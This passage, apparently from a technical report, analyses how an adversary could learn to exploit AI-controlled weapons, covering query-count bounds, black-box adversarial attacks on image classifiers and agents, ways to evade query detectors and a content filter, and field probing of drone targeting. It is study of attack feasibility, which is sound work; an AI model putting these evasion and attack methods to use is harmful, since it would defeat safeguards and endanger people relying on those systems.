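with $S$ situations, $A$ actions to choose from, $H$ steps in an episode, and a result within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The formula lets the learner earn up to one point at every step. If the whole engagement is worth at most one point, it becomes $SAH/\varepsilon^2$. For 1,024 situations, five actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, that makes about 10 million engagements, ignoring constants and logarithms.

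In the worst case, no method can do much better. But *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys results in which known structure replaces the factor $SA$ with something that can be much smaller, such as a measure of how many features matter. Real targets probably have a lot of structure, since a neural network tends to treat similar situations alike. For Go, the formula would give an absurdly large number of games, yet Wang and colleagues needed only about a million. The figure of 10 million engagements is therefore best treated as an estimate for an adversary that can't apply what it learns in one situation to any other.

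### From an imperfect model to a lost advantage

An adversary can use its observations to build a model of the target, then search for a counter-policy against that model. The model will contain errors, which add up over an engagement.

Let the total payoff of an engagement lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that at each step, the model puts at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability in the wrong place. One can then picture the model and reality running side by side and doing the same thing at each step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. After $T$ steps they are still together with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. Only the engagements in which they have parted can have different payoffs, and these differ by at most 1. So the model misstates the value $V$ of any counter-policy by at most

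$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{model}}| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon$$

For $T = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the middle expression is 0.18 and the simpler bound $T\varepsilon$ is 0.2. By the simpler bound, a counter-policy that wins 75 percent of engagements in the model is guaranteed to win at least 55 percent against the real target. If ordinary tactics already win 60 percent, the counter-policy might be no improvement at all. Over 200 steps the simpler bound is 2, which is useless because a payoff between 0 and 1 can't be off by more than 1.

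Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this kind of reasoning and construct a case in which the error is as large as their bound allows. They also show that the best counter-policy in the model can fall short of the true best response by up to twice the error, here 0.4, because the model may overrate the former and underrate the latter. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from better ways to train the model rather than more careful analysis. In practice many errors would cancel out, so a typical loss should be smaller than these limits.

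Reaching a per-step error of 0.01 also takes many observations. If the target chooses between two actions, the adversary needs 9,604 observations per situation, a hundred times as many as for an error of 0.1.

Where the model's errors occur matters more than their average size. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the bound for models whose error is measured on recorded behaviour, with a second term that grows as the counter-policy departs from that behaviour. Exploits tend to depart far from it. Large rings seldom appeared in KataGo's ordinary games, so a model of KataGo built from those games could have been accurate on average but wrong about how KataGo responds to rings.

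### A lower bound on queries

All the counts so far depend on a particular search method. Głuch and Urbanke prove a minimum number of attempts that holds for any search method, but only for attacks on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories.

Their adversary asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the target calls a certain image a vehicle. After $q$ answers there are at most $2^q$ possible patterns of answers, so the adversary can end up with at most $2^q$ different attack plans, where a plan is a rule for altering each input slightly. It doesn't know the target's training data, so for all it knows the target could be any of a huge number of classifiers. Let $s$ be the largest share of those classifiers against which any single plan works. Then $2^q$ plans cover a share of at most $2^q s$, and an adversary who wants to succeed with probability $1-\kappa$ needs

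$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

queries. If no plan works on more than one in a million possible targets, a 99 percent chance of success takes at least 20 queries.

The share $s$ is small when the decision boundary, which separates inputs that the target classifies differently, varies a lot with the training data. Głuch and Urbanke say such boundaries have high entropy, meaning they are hard to predict. One of their examples is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the class of the most similar training example. Knowing its boundary in one region tells an adversary almost nothing about its boundary elsewhere, and on a simple two-dimensional task the minimum number of queries grows in proportion to the number of training examples. If the boundary is a straight line, the adversary can find two points on it by repeated halving and work out the rest. This takes about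 20 queries for a precision of one part in a thousand, regardless of the amount of training data.

The theorem holds even for an adversary with unlimited computing power, but its standard for success is high, since the attack must do at least half the damage, across all inputs, that would be possible with complete knowledge. A different standard can completely change how many queries are needed. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies the stricter problem of verifying that a classifier resists small alterations to its inputs, and finds simple kinds of classifier for which no fixed number of queries is enough.

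The counting argument still applies to an autonomous agent, but its numbers don't. An adversary can present a drone with only some situations, but one engagement with 20 yes-or-no decisions can reveal up to 20 bits, so a minimum of 20 queries might become a minimum of one engagement. An adversary in a war also needs only one exploit that works, and an exploit that works on half of all possible targets makes $s$ so large that the bound is almost meaningless. Głuch and Urbanke estimate $s$ for artificial tasks, and estimating it for a trained policy would be much harder.

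An agent may also remember what happened earlier in the engagement. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove that against some targets with memory, the number of engagements an adversary needs grows exponentially with the length of each engagement. For example, if the target makes a mistake only after one exact sequence of 20 two-way choices, there are about a million sequences to try, and all the wrong ones produce the same result. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* shows that computing a best response to such targets can also be as hard as a problem on which cryptographers base codes. The adversary's prospects are better if the target has a short memory and behaves consistently, the case for which *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) derives bounds. The exponential results concern targets that theorists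 designed to be difficult, and a real drone is unlikely to behave that way.

### Many identical copies

If a hundred drones run the same software, an encounter with any of them counts towards the same total. The adversary still needs 299 attempts, but an army with 30 encounters a day can make them in ten days.

The units can divide the list of tactics between them when successes are unmistakable, but when results are noisy, their speed depends on how often they share them. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) studies $k$ searchers looking for the best of several options with uncertain rewards. If they share results only once, at the end, they can find it about $\sqrt{k}$ times as fast as one searcher, and in general no method does better. If they share over several rounds and drop the weakest options after each, they can find it nearly $k$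 times as fast. For 100 units, the speedup is about 10 times with one round of sharing and nearly 100 times with several. Dividing the list doesn't remove the need to share, because the unit that gets the two closest contenders may need almost as many attempts as a single searcher would.

A defender can make the copies of an agent differ. Suppose there are four equally common variants that look the same from outside, and a different 1 percent of tactics works against each. A blind search finds its first success as quickly as it would against identical copies, but the tactic it finds works only about one time in four when repeated, so the adversary has more trouble recognising that it works and gains less from using it.

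### A target that changes midway

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight argue in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* that computer systems often gain little protection by altering themselves at intervals while an attacker searches for an exploit. This is so even though, in their model, a change can undo the attacker's work at any stage, whether the attacker is probing the system, constructing an exploit or launching it.

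If one tactic in 1,000 works against a fixed target, an adversary who searches blindly but never repeats a failure needs about 500 attempts on average. If the target changes after every attempt, the adversary learns nothing from earlier failures and needs 1,000 on average. Constant change therefore only doubles the average, but it raises the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of success from 950 to 2,995.

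A change in the target does more harm to an adversary that learns gradually. If the target changes after 50 observations, the adversary never gets the 96 it needs. Old observations can also mislead it. Liu and colleagues mention a target that plays rock for the first half of a match and paper for the second. Over 100 rounds, an adversary that responds to the overall totals plays paper throughout, winning 50 rounds and tying 50. An adversary that notices the switch five rounds after it happens and changes to scissors wins 95.

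Evans and colleagues point out that an exploit survives the change if it doesn't depend on what the defender altered, and most of the later exploits against KataGo were still variations on the ring. With an exploit that does depend on it, the adversary has to recover its costs before the next change. If an exploit takes 299 attempts to find, each costing one unit, and then gains 20 units per use, the adversary must use it 15 times to break even. Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015) prove in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* that, in their game model of such a contest, the defender has a strategy that makes a rational attacker give up.

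### One engagement through all the formulas

A hypothetical drone hunts trucks on a supply road. In each engagement it decides 12 times whether to stay with the truck or break off, and it distinguishes 40 situations. Ordinary driving gets a truck through 20 percent of the time. The drivers have thought of 200 manoeuvres. Four always work and the rest do no better than ordinary driving, but nobody knows which four. Ten trucks a day meet identical drones, and the manufacturer updates the software every 30 days.

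| What the drivers know or want to find out | Engagements | Time at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 200 known rules the drone follows, from clear yes-or-no outcomes | at least 8 | 1 day |
| The same, misreading one outcome in five | at least 28 | 3 days |
| A manoeuvre that always works, by blind trial and retesting | about 137 | 2 weeks |
| How the drone acts in every situation, to within 0.1 | 320 | 32 days |
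| Whether any manoeuvre raises success from 20 to 40 percent | about 8,000 | 2 years |
| How the drone acts in every situation, to within 0.01 | 32,000 | 9 years |
| A near-best response with no known structure, choosing among three actions | about 144,000 | 39 years |

The number in the first row could be even lower. Singling out one rule in 200 takes 7.6 bits of information, and the drone's 12 decisions in one well-chosen engagement could reveal that much. Głuch and Urbanke's argument gives a similarly low minimum: the drivers need six yes-or-no answers if each manoeuvre works against 2 percent of the drones the manufacturer might have trained.

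The attempts in the fourth row would finish just after the 30-day update, and their result would be of little use anyway. With an error of 0.1 at each of 12 decisions, a model's estimate of a manoeuvre's chance of success could be off by as much as 0.72. Reducing the error to 0.01 would lower that to 0.11, but would take nine years. For the fifth row, the formula gives 79 attempts per manoeuvre. The table uses about half that number because the drivers already know how well ordinary driving works.

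Blind trial works surprisingly well. By the formula, the drivers need 149 attempts for a 95 percent chance of trying at least one of the four good manoeuvres, or 105 if they never repeat one. About 23 of those 105 attempts succeed, most of them by luck, and three rounds of retesting remove nearly all the lucky ones. The drivers lose around 103 trucks over the 137 engagements of the search, compared with about 110 under ordinary driving. The search therefore loses them no extra trucks, provided the trucks have to run anyway and the failed manoeuvres are no worse than ordinary driving. They then have 16 days to use what they found before the next update.

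## Black-box attacks that economise on queries

The drivers on the supply road treat each manoeuvre as unrelated to the others, so they learn nothing from a failure about what to try next. An adversary learns more from each attempt if it can repeat an input with a small change, because the difference in the target's answer helps it choose the next change. Most research on this concerns image classifiers. The adversary looks for an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the target misclassifies it. The number of queries needed has fallen from hundreds of thousands to, in favourable cases, a few dozen.

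### Searching with scores

If the target returns its confidence along with its answer, the adversary can alter an image little by little until the target is more confident in a wrong answer than in the right one. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the usual rules, under which the adversary has a fixed number of queries and a limit on how far the image may change. The attack fails if the queries run out before the target gives a wrong answer.

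To a computer, a colour photograph 299 pixels square is a list of 268,203 numbers. The adversary wants the gradient, which is how much the model's confidence rises or falls as each number changes. An adversary who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient directly, while one who doesn't could estimate it by changing one number at a time and watching the confidence, but would need at least one query per number before taking a single step. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2018) reports that many early attacks needed hundreds of thousands of queries for an image of this size.

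It is cheaper to change all the numbers at once, at random. The adversary adds a faint random pattern $\delta_k$ to the image $x$, reads the score, subtracts the same pattern, and reads the score again. After $m$ such pairs, it estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big[J(x+\sigma\delta_k)-J(x-\sigma\delta_k)\big]\,\delta_k$$

where $J$ is the target's confidence in the answer the adversary wants and $\sigma$ sets how faint the patterns are. Patterns that raise the score count in favour and patterns that lower it count against, while their accidental features tend to cancel out. The adversary moves the image a little in the direction $\hat g$ and starts again.

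The number of queries needed still grows with the size of the image, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With $q$ mutually perpendicular random directions in $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient averages $q/d$. For 200 directions and 268,203 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An image with ten times as many dimensions needs ten times as many directions for the same accuracy.

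Adversaries get round this by searching fewer dimensions. If they allow only coarse patterns on a grid of 56 by 56 cells, 9,408 numbers remain and the cosine rises to about 0.15, provided that coarse changes are what matter. The estimate can also be rough. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that an attack fools the target more than 70 percent of the time if it gets the direction of change right for only the most influential 20 to 30 percent of the numbers.

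### Searching with labels alone

A target that returns only "vehicle" or "not a vehicle" gives the same answer to almost every small change. As Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, explain, the label usually changes only close to the decision boundary, so the adversary has to find that boundary and stay near it. HopSkipJump, a widely used attack from 2020, works like this:

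1. The adversary starts with an image that the target already gets wrong, such as a photograph of something else, and blends it with the original. By repeatedly halving the interval between a blend that works and one that doesn't, it finds the boundary to within a thousandth in about ten queries.
2. From that point it tries many small random changes. Each takes one query and shows which side of the boundary the changed image is on. The adversary adds up the changes that keep the target fooled and subtracts the rest, which gives an estimate of the direction leading away from the boundary.
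3. It moves in that direction, then blends back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again, now at a point that looks more like the original.

It repeats these steps until the image is close enough to the original or the queries run out.

An adversary that gets only yes-or-no answers loses surprisingly little at the second step. Xu and colleagues prove that the squared cosine then averages about $2q/\pi d$ for large $q$, which is 64 percent of its value with exact slopes, so the adversary needs only about 1.6 times as many directions. More of the extra queries probably go to getting closer to the original, because the adversary starts far from it and has to find the boundary again after every step. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) gives figures of dozens of queries for strong attacks with scores and thousands for attacks with labels alone. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query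 Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes attacks with scores as generally harder to defend against too.

RayS, another attack from 2020, avoids estimating a gradient. If each number in the image may change by at most a fixed amount, the best attack usually changes nearly all of them by the full amount, so the adversary only has to find out which to raise and which to lower. RayS starts by raising them all, then reverses the direction for one block at a time, using smaller blocks as it proceeds, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer.

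### How far the counts have fallen

The figures in this paragraph are historical. The Boundary Attack of 2017, the first to use only the target's labels, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably in large photographs. Du and colleagues report that it took as many as 400,000 to fool a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels square. A 2018 attack that used the target's scores still needed a median of more than 10,000 queries on ImageNet, a standard collection of ordinary photographs. Du and colleagues then dropped the requirement that the result resemble any particular picture. They repeated one small pattern across a plain grey image and needed 1,701 queries on average to make the target assign whatever label they chose, with a 100 percent success rate. This method would suit an adversary who doesn't care what a decoy looks like to people.

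Attacks are difficult to compare because researchers set different limits on how much an attack may change the input, and they test different targets. The table gives results on ImageNet photographs for attacks that use only the labels the model returns. Debenedetti and colleagues measured the results for ResNet-50, and Xu and colleagues measured those for CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions. The table gives the limits as a share of the range from black to full brightness.

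| Attack | Target | Limit on change | Queries | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (2017) | ResNet-50 | 2.6% typical | 4,555 | half |
| OPT (2018) | ResNet-50 | 2.6% typical | 9,731 | half |
| Sign-OPT (2019) | ResNet-50 | 2.6% typical | 2,873 | half |
| HopSkipJump (2020) | ResNet-50 | 2.6% typical | 1,752 | half |
| HopSkipJump (2020) | ResNet-50 | 3.1% maximum | 3,591 | half |
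| RayS (2020) | ResNet-50 | 3.1% maximum | 328 | half |
| Sign-OPT (2019) | CLIP | 3.2% typical | 10,000 | 19% |
| ARS-OPT (2025) | CLIP | 3.2% typical | 10,000 | 31% |
| PARS-OPT with two surrogates (2025) | CLIP | 3.2% typical | 2,000 | 49% |
| PARS-OPT with two surrogates (2025) | CLIP | 3.2% typical | 10,000 | 79% |

The choice of target matters as much as the choice of attack. Sign-OPT fooled ResNet-50 on half the images with fewer than 3,000 queries, but it fooled CLIP on only 19 percent with 10,000 queries, even though the limit on changes to the image was slightly looser for CLIP.

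Much of the recent progress also depends on surrogates, stand-in models that the adversary uses to find promising directions before querying the target. Against one older network, Inception-v4, the best 2025 attack without a surrogate did no better after 10,000 queries than an attack from 2020. Against a more modern network, it left a little over half as much visible change as the 2020 attack. An adversary who knows too little about a target to build a surrogate should therefore expect to need a number of queries closer to that of older attacks.

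Query counts are lowest for attacks that accept a modest success rate. With 50 queries for each ImageNet photograph, the attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues raised the success rate against ResNet-50 by 32.5 percent over the best earlier method, while using about two-thirds as many queries. It derives its starting pattern from the photograph without using any queries. It then reverses patches of that pattern at once, so it has between 6,000 and 20,000 units to adjust instead of about 150,000 numbers.

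When the attacker can see the classifier's scores, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reports an average of 63 queries to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with a maximum change of 3.1 percent, and success on all 100 images tried. For a classifier hardened against such attacks, it reports only slightly more queries, 72. That figure is probably too low, because in another of the paper's tests the same attack lowered the hardened classifier's accuracy only from 82.6 to 81.3 percent.

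These limits all describe faint changes across the whole image, which an adversary could not paint on a truck. Visible marks on a small area are closer to what an adversary could make. *STROKE* (2026) places such marks on about 1 or 2 percent of an ImageNet photograph and, using the model's scores, reaches high success rates against ResNet-50 within a few thousand queries.

### Agents that act over time

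An agent sees a new image at every step, and its actions affect what it sees next. An adversary that attacked each image separately would need hundreds of queries per step.

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network once to produce a suitable alteration for any image. The target agents control simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using 84-by-84-pixel camera images. The adversary may change each pixel value by at most 3.1 percent. It can observe the target's actions and the resulting rewards, but not the target's weights.

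The attack has three main parts. A shadow value function estimates how much reward the target will collect after it sees a given altered image and takes a given action. A generator learns to produce alterations for which the shadow value function predicts little reward, and a further network pushes it towards alterations that look natural. A world model learns from recorded experience to predict the next image and reward, so the adversary can add four imagined steps to each real one. Training alternates between improving the shadow value function and improving the generator, with the other held fixed each time.

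In Cheetah Run, where the target has to make a simulated animal run, the target scores 859 when nobody interferes:

| Attack | Score under attack | Environment steps in training | Queries to the target in training | Queries per step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBA | 1.6 | 160,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| SEBA without the world model | 0.2 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| OPTIMAL, an earlier trained attacker | 272 | 4 million | 4 million | 0 |
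| SimBA, a separate attack on each image | 52 | none | none | 400 |
| Square, a separate attack on each image | 183 | none | none | 202 |

SEBA also reduced scores in the four other MuJoCo tasks from 718–944 to 0.3–36. SimBA uses 400 queries a step, so it would use as many queries in 2,000 steps as SEBA's training does in total (800,000). An adversary who expects to attack for longer than that would need fewer queries by training once with SEBA.

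On Atari video games, SEBA used 80,000 environment steps and 400,000 queries, while OPTIMAL used 2 million of each. SEBA cut the target agent's score from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. An attacker with access to the agent's weights lowered the score further in all three games.

Huang and colleagues could also steer a target's actions. In each MuJoCo task, they picked one of the target's controls and a narrow range of settings for it, and their alterations put the control in that range 91 to 99 percent of the time. This is like choosing which way a drone turns.

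The world model reduces the number of environment steps but not the number of queries to the target. SEBA needs 800,000 queries with or without it, because the attacker must still query the real target about each imagined situation. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 160,000 steps are only 160 episodes, which an army might conceivably manage. But the adversary would then see only 160,000 of the target's decisions, a fifth of what SEBA uses, and it could not choose the images. It would also need access between the camera and the policy to alter what the target sees.

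### Queries that cost more than others

Debenedetti and colleagues evaluate attacks with a formula that gives flagged queries a high weight. They found that flagged queries made up between 50 and 84 percent of all queries in existing label-only attacks.

They reduced the share of flagged queries by changing how the adversary finds the boundary. Repeatedly halving the interval finds it to within a thousandth in about ten queries, around five of them flagged. If the adversary instead starts on the safe side and moves in steps of a thousandth until a query is flagged, it may need 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. It can also take about 32 large steps, then go back one and take up to 32 small ones, which uses around 63 queries with two flagged. Flagged queries are harder to avoid when the adversary tries random changes around a boundary point, because about half of the changes land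 on the wrong side and it can't know in advance which.

The new versions reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. OPT's flagged queries fell from 4,975 to 686, but its unflagged queries rose about 350-fold. HopSkipJump's unflagged queries rose about 1,400-fold. RayS was much easier to adapt. Its flagged queries fell by about half, to between 103 and 181 depending on the task, and its unflagged queries rose two- to threefold.

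Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial filter for sexual images. To get an image through, the adapted version needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, while the original needed 225, of which 172 were flagged. The alterations had to be about four times as strong as in the laboratory tests, and were visible. The researchers think this is because a real service accepts only ordinary image files, whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the adversary can't make the tiny adjustments that such attacks rely on.

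Salmani and colleagues assign a penalty to unflagged queries as well as flagged ones, and the adversary uses the ratio of the two penalties to choose where to search. If the penalty for a flagged query is nine times that for an unflagged one, the adversary first tests a point a tenth of the way from the safe end, instead of halfway. With a ratio of 1,000, halving the interval incurs about 2.5 times the total penalty of this method. The adversary also reduces the penalty from the random changes by trying them around a point slightly on the safe side of the boundary, where fewer are flagged, and gives the flagged ones more weight in the estimate.

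In one of their ImageNet tests, a flagged query counted 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, so the adversary's budget of 250,000 allowed at most 250 flagged queries. The two changes together roughly halved the visible alteration left by HopSkipJump. Their attacks beat the adapted HopSkipJump of Debenedetti and colleagues even when unflagged queries didn't count towards the budget.

A similar method would work outdoors. If a drone reliably ignores a vehicle under 20 layers of camouflage netting, the crew could remove one layer before each flight and find the point at which the drone reacts after at most 20 flights and one attack. Halving the range of possible thicknesses with each flight would take four or five flights, but about half of them would end in an attack. Both searches vary only the thickness of the netting, so they find the boundary along a single line, while an image attack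 repeats such a search many times in different directions. The crew also has to be sure that whenever the drone didn't attack, it had the vehicle in view and rejected it as a target.

### Detecting repeated queries

The remaining flagged queries may still alert a defender. Unflagged queries can also reveal the attack because they look alike. Blacklight, a detector published in 2022, stores a compact fingerprint of each input and raises an alarm when a new input nearly matches an earlier one.

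*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with a memory of only the last 50 queries. An attacker who used scores fooled an ordinary classifier before the alarm in 24 of 100 attempts. In the other 76, the detector caught the attacker after 17 queries on average. It raised no false alarms on 117,577 landmark photographs, 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures or 4,890 spoken commands, so it may be practical to compare queries across many users, which would make it harder for an attacker to avoid detection by spreading queries over many accounts.

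An attacker who suspects such a detector can send harmless images between rounds of the attack. Against a hardened classifier, sending 35 after each round raised the attacker's success rate from 13 in 100 to 23 in 100. With longer gaps between rounds, the attacker almost always succeeded. The extra images slow the attack, and the attacker has to guess how much of the query history the detector stores. Some newer attacks may not need them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks.

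Such detectors would be hard to use on a drone. Successive video frames are nearly identical even when nobody is attacking, so a detector that looks for near-matches would constantly raise false alarms. To detect probing, an army would have to compare whole engagements instead, and look for an enemy who keeps presenting the same scene with small variations. This would require its drones to send back their video.

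### Could an adversary do this to a weapon?

To use any of these methods, the adversary has to show the target nearly the same input many times and read each answer. Online services often allow both. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes how researchers found that Proofpoint, an email security company, was attaching its spam model's scores to the messages it scanned, so they could collect as many answers as they liked by sending emails. In China, fraudsters used a phone that bypassed its own camera to feed made-up faces into a facial recognition app, apparently with no limit on attempts. But many systems don't let the adversary read answers directly, so the adversary has to infer them from what happens next. When a network defence catches malware, the only sign may be that the malware stops reporting back.

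A drone that dives into its target is among the hardest systems to query, because each one flies only once and the adversary sees only its flight path. At ten encounters a day, the 328 queries that RayS needs would take 33 days, and the 1,752 that HopSkipJump needs would take nearly six months. The adversary would then have an even chance of having found an alteration that works, and only for one view of one vehicle. A passing cloud also changes a truck's brightness by more than the 3 percent that these attacks change it.

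If the adversary misjudges one in ten of the agent's reactions, it has only a 35 percent chance of getting every step of a ten-step binary search right. Repeating each step three times and taking the majority result raises that chance to 75 percent but triples the number of encounters.

A vehicle with a changeable display on its roof could show the drone hundreds of variants during one approach. But the drone's course would probably reveal only a few changes in its decisions, and the vehicle's crew would have trouble telling which variant caused them.

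Stationary weapons and sensors are more promising targets for the adversary. An automated gun or air-defence system may watch the same ground for weeks, and an enemy could send cheap decoys past it at the same hour each day to see whether it turns towards them. The enemy might get tens of responses a day this way, enough to search along a few lines, as in the netting example, but not to estimate a gradient in thousands of dimensions. The operator could also prevent this by keeping the system still until it fires.

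An adversary that captures a working drone can query its model many times, even if it can't extract the weights. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that label-only attacks suit devices, such as phones or self-driving systems, that an adversary physically holds but whose hardware protects the model inside. The adversary could put the drone's camera in front of a screen and watch how its controls move. At one image a second, HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries would take about half an hour, and SEBA's 800,000 would take a little over nine days.

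## Watching and probing the target's behaviour

An adversary that can't show a drone the same scene hundreds of times can still study how the drone decides and plan accordingly. It can observe passively, by recording what the drone does in situations that arise anyway, or it can probe, by setting up a situation to see how the drone reacts. Passive observation usually takes fewer resources and doesn't alert the drone's operators. But the adversary can't choose the situations, and many of them won't help it distinguish between possible explanations of the drone's behaviour.

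### When a probe is worth many observations

Suppose a drone attacks one vehicle in each convoy, and the adversary thinks it picks either the largest or the hottest. In most convoys the largest vehicle is also the hottest, so watching the attack doesn't show which explanation is right. If the largest and hottest are different vehicles in one convoy out of 50, the adversary has to wait for 50 convoys on average to see one that helps. Alternatively, it can park a large truck with a cold engine beside a small one with a hot engine and see which the drone attacks.

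If the drone attacks the vehicle its rule picks 90 percent of the time and the other one 10 percent of the time, an attack on the small hot truck is nine times as likely under "hottest" as under "largest". After seeing one such attack, an adversary that began with even odds should think "hottest" 90 percent likely, and a second would raise that to almost 99 percent. Those two probes provide about as much evidence as 100 ordinary convoys. The saving is this large only because ordinary convoys so rarely separate the two explanations. If half of them did, two probes would replace about four convoys.

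The adversary also needs to have the right explanation among those it is considering. If the drone attacks whichever vehicle is furthest north, the result depends on how the adversary happened to park the trucks. Repeating the probe with the same arrangement would make the adversary increasingly confident in a false explanation.

### Choosing the most informative probe

Sometimes the adversary wants to measure a quantity, such as the range at which a drone reacts. Statisticians compare possible probes for this purpose by their Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the target's reactions depend on the unknown quantity. For a probe $u$ and an unknown quantity $\theta$, it is

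$$F(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(a \mid u,\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

where $p(a \mid u,\theta)$ is the probability that the target reacts with action $a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over its possible reactions. After many repetitions of a probe, the typical error of a good estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{F}$, so a probe with four times the information needs a quarter as many repetitions.

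For example, suppose a drone is less likely to attack a decoy the further away it is, and the adversary wants to find the distance at which it attacks half the time. Suppose also that the probability of an attack follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and is 73 percent when the decoy is 50 metres closer than that distance and 98 percent when it is 200 metres closer. If the adversary places every decoy at the distance it is trying to find, 16 probes give a typical error of 25 metres. If it places them 200 metres closer, it needs about 226 probes for the same accuracy, because the drone nearly always attacks and the adversary learns little from each attack.

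The best place for the decoys is at the distance the adversary is trying to find, so the adversary has to start with a guess, probe there, improve the guess and probe again.

*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies this procedure in games where a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds. An adversary that sets up a situation for a drone is in the leader's position. The follower usually picks responses that score low on its cost function, but sometimes picks worse ones. The leader knows the general form of this function but not its parameters. After each round, the leader estimates the parameters that make the responses so far most likely, then makes the move with the most Fisher information under that estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the estimates converge on the true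 parameters.

They simulated a game with three unknown numbers, gave the leader 20 rounds, and repeated this 50 times. The estimates varied less when the leader chose informative moves than when it moved at random. They also considered a leader that incurs losses from its moves, so it weighs the expected loss from each move against the information it would bring, and gives information less weight as the game goes on. In simulations of 100 rounds, this leader got close to its best strategy sooner than one that always made the move it currently expected to lose least from, but the two did about equally well later on.

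That last result assumes that different numbers lead to different responses whatever the leader does, so the leader learns something from every move. The assumption fails in the convoy example, because a leader that sent only ordinary convoys would never learn which rule the drone follows. Probing probably matters more in such cases than in the simulated game. On the other hand, three numbers in a known equation are far easier to estimate than the policy of an unfamiliar drone.

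### Recognising a tactic from a known list

If the adversary knows every tactic the target might use, part of one engagement may be enough to tell which one the target is using. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School tested this in simulations where the target is an attacking swarm and the defenders try to work out its tactic.

In *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024) simulated ten attackers flying at ten unarmed defenders in two dimensions. The attackers' four possible tactics combined two yes-or-no features. The first was whether the attackers communicated to divide the defenders among themselves; without communication, several may chase the same one. The second was whether each attacker flew towards the point where it expected to intercept a defender or towards the defender's current position. The defenders flew in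 random straight lines at 5 to 40 percent of the attackers' speed and served only to make the attackers manoeuvre.

The researchers simulated 4,800 engagements, 1,200 with each tactic. They trained neural networks on 2,880 of them, used 720 to adjust the training, and tested the networks on the other 1,200. The networks received every attacker's position and velocity at each time step. From the first 20 time steps, they identified the tactic with up to 97 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. An average engagement lasted 133 steps, so the defenders would still have about 85 percent of it to respond. Watching for 58 steps instead of 20 improved accuracy by less than four percentage points. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved when both swarms grew to as many as 100 agents, presumably because every extra attacker reveals the same tactic.

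The networks also coped well with noise. Peltier and colleagues added random errors to every measurement. At the heaviest setting, the typical error was half the attackers' top speed in velocity and 20 distance units in position, when the swarms started only 40 units apart in each direction. Accuracy was still about 80 percent when the networks used all 58 time steps. The errors were independent and would partly cancel out over 58 steps and ten attackers, which helps explain the result. The researchers assumed that the radar never loses an attacker or confuses two of them, which would produce a different kind of error.

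Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, then asked how many defenders this takes and how they should fly. They trained a network using 72,000 simulated engagements with 1 to 15 defenders. With two to five defenders against ten attackers, it identified the attackers' tactic 75 to 94 percent of the time. Having more defenders than attackers did not improve the results further.

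Accuracy also depended on how the defenders moved. The researchers tried five patterns, and a network trained on all of them was more than 90 percent accurate for every pattern except one, in which the defenders flew straight at the attackers. They think this pattern did worst because the attackers hardly had to manoeuvre, so all four tactics looked much the same, just as the two explanations of the drone predict the same attack on an ordinary convoy.

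Next, they used a computer to design the defenders' paths. For each candidate set of paths, it simulated the attackers' response under each of the four tactics and added up the network's confidence in the right answer, for a maximum total of 400 percent. It then adjusted the paths to raise the total, within limits on speed, acceleration and airspace. In one engagement this raised the total by 22 percent. With a network trained on a larger set of 200,000 simulated engagements, the best designs reached 399 percent. In another example, the researchers drew the permitted airspace to keep the defenders out of the attackers' reach, which suggests that defenders can probe well without losing any aircraft. However, they showed the designed paths for only a few simulated engagements, so it is hard to say how large the gain would usually be.

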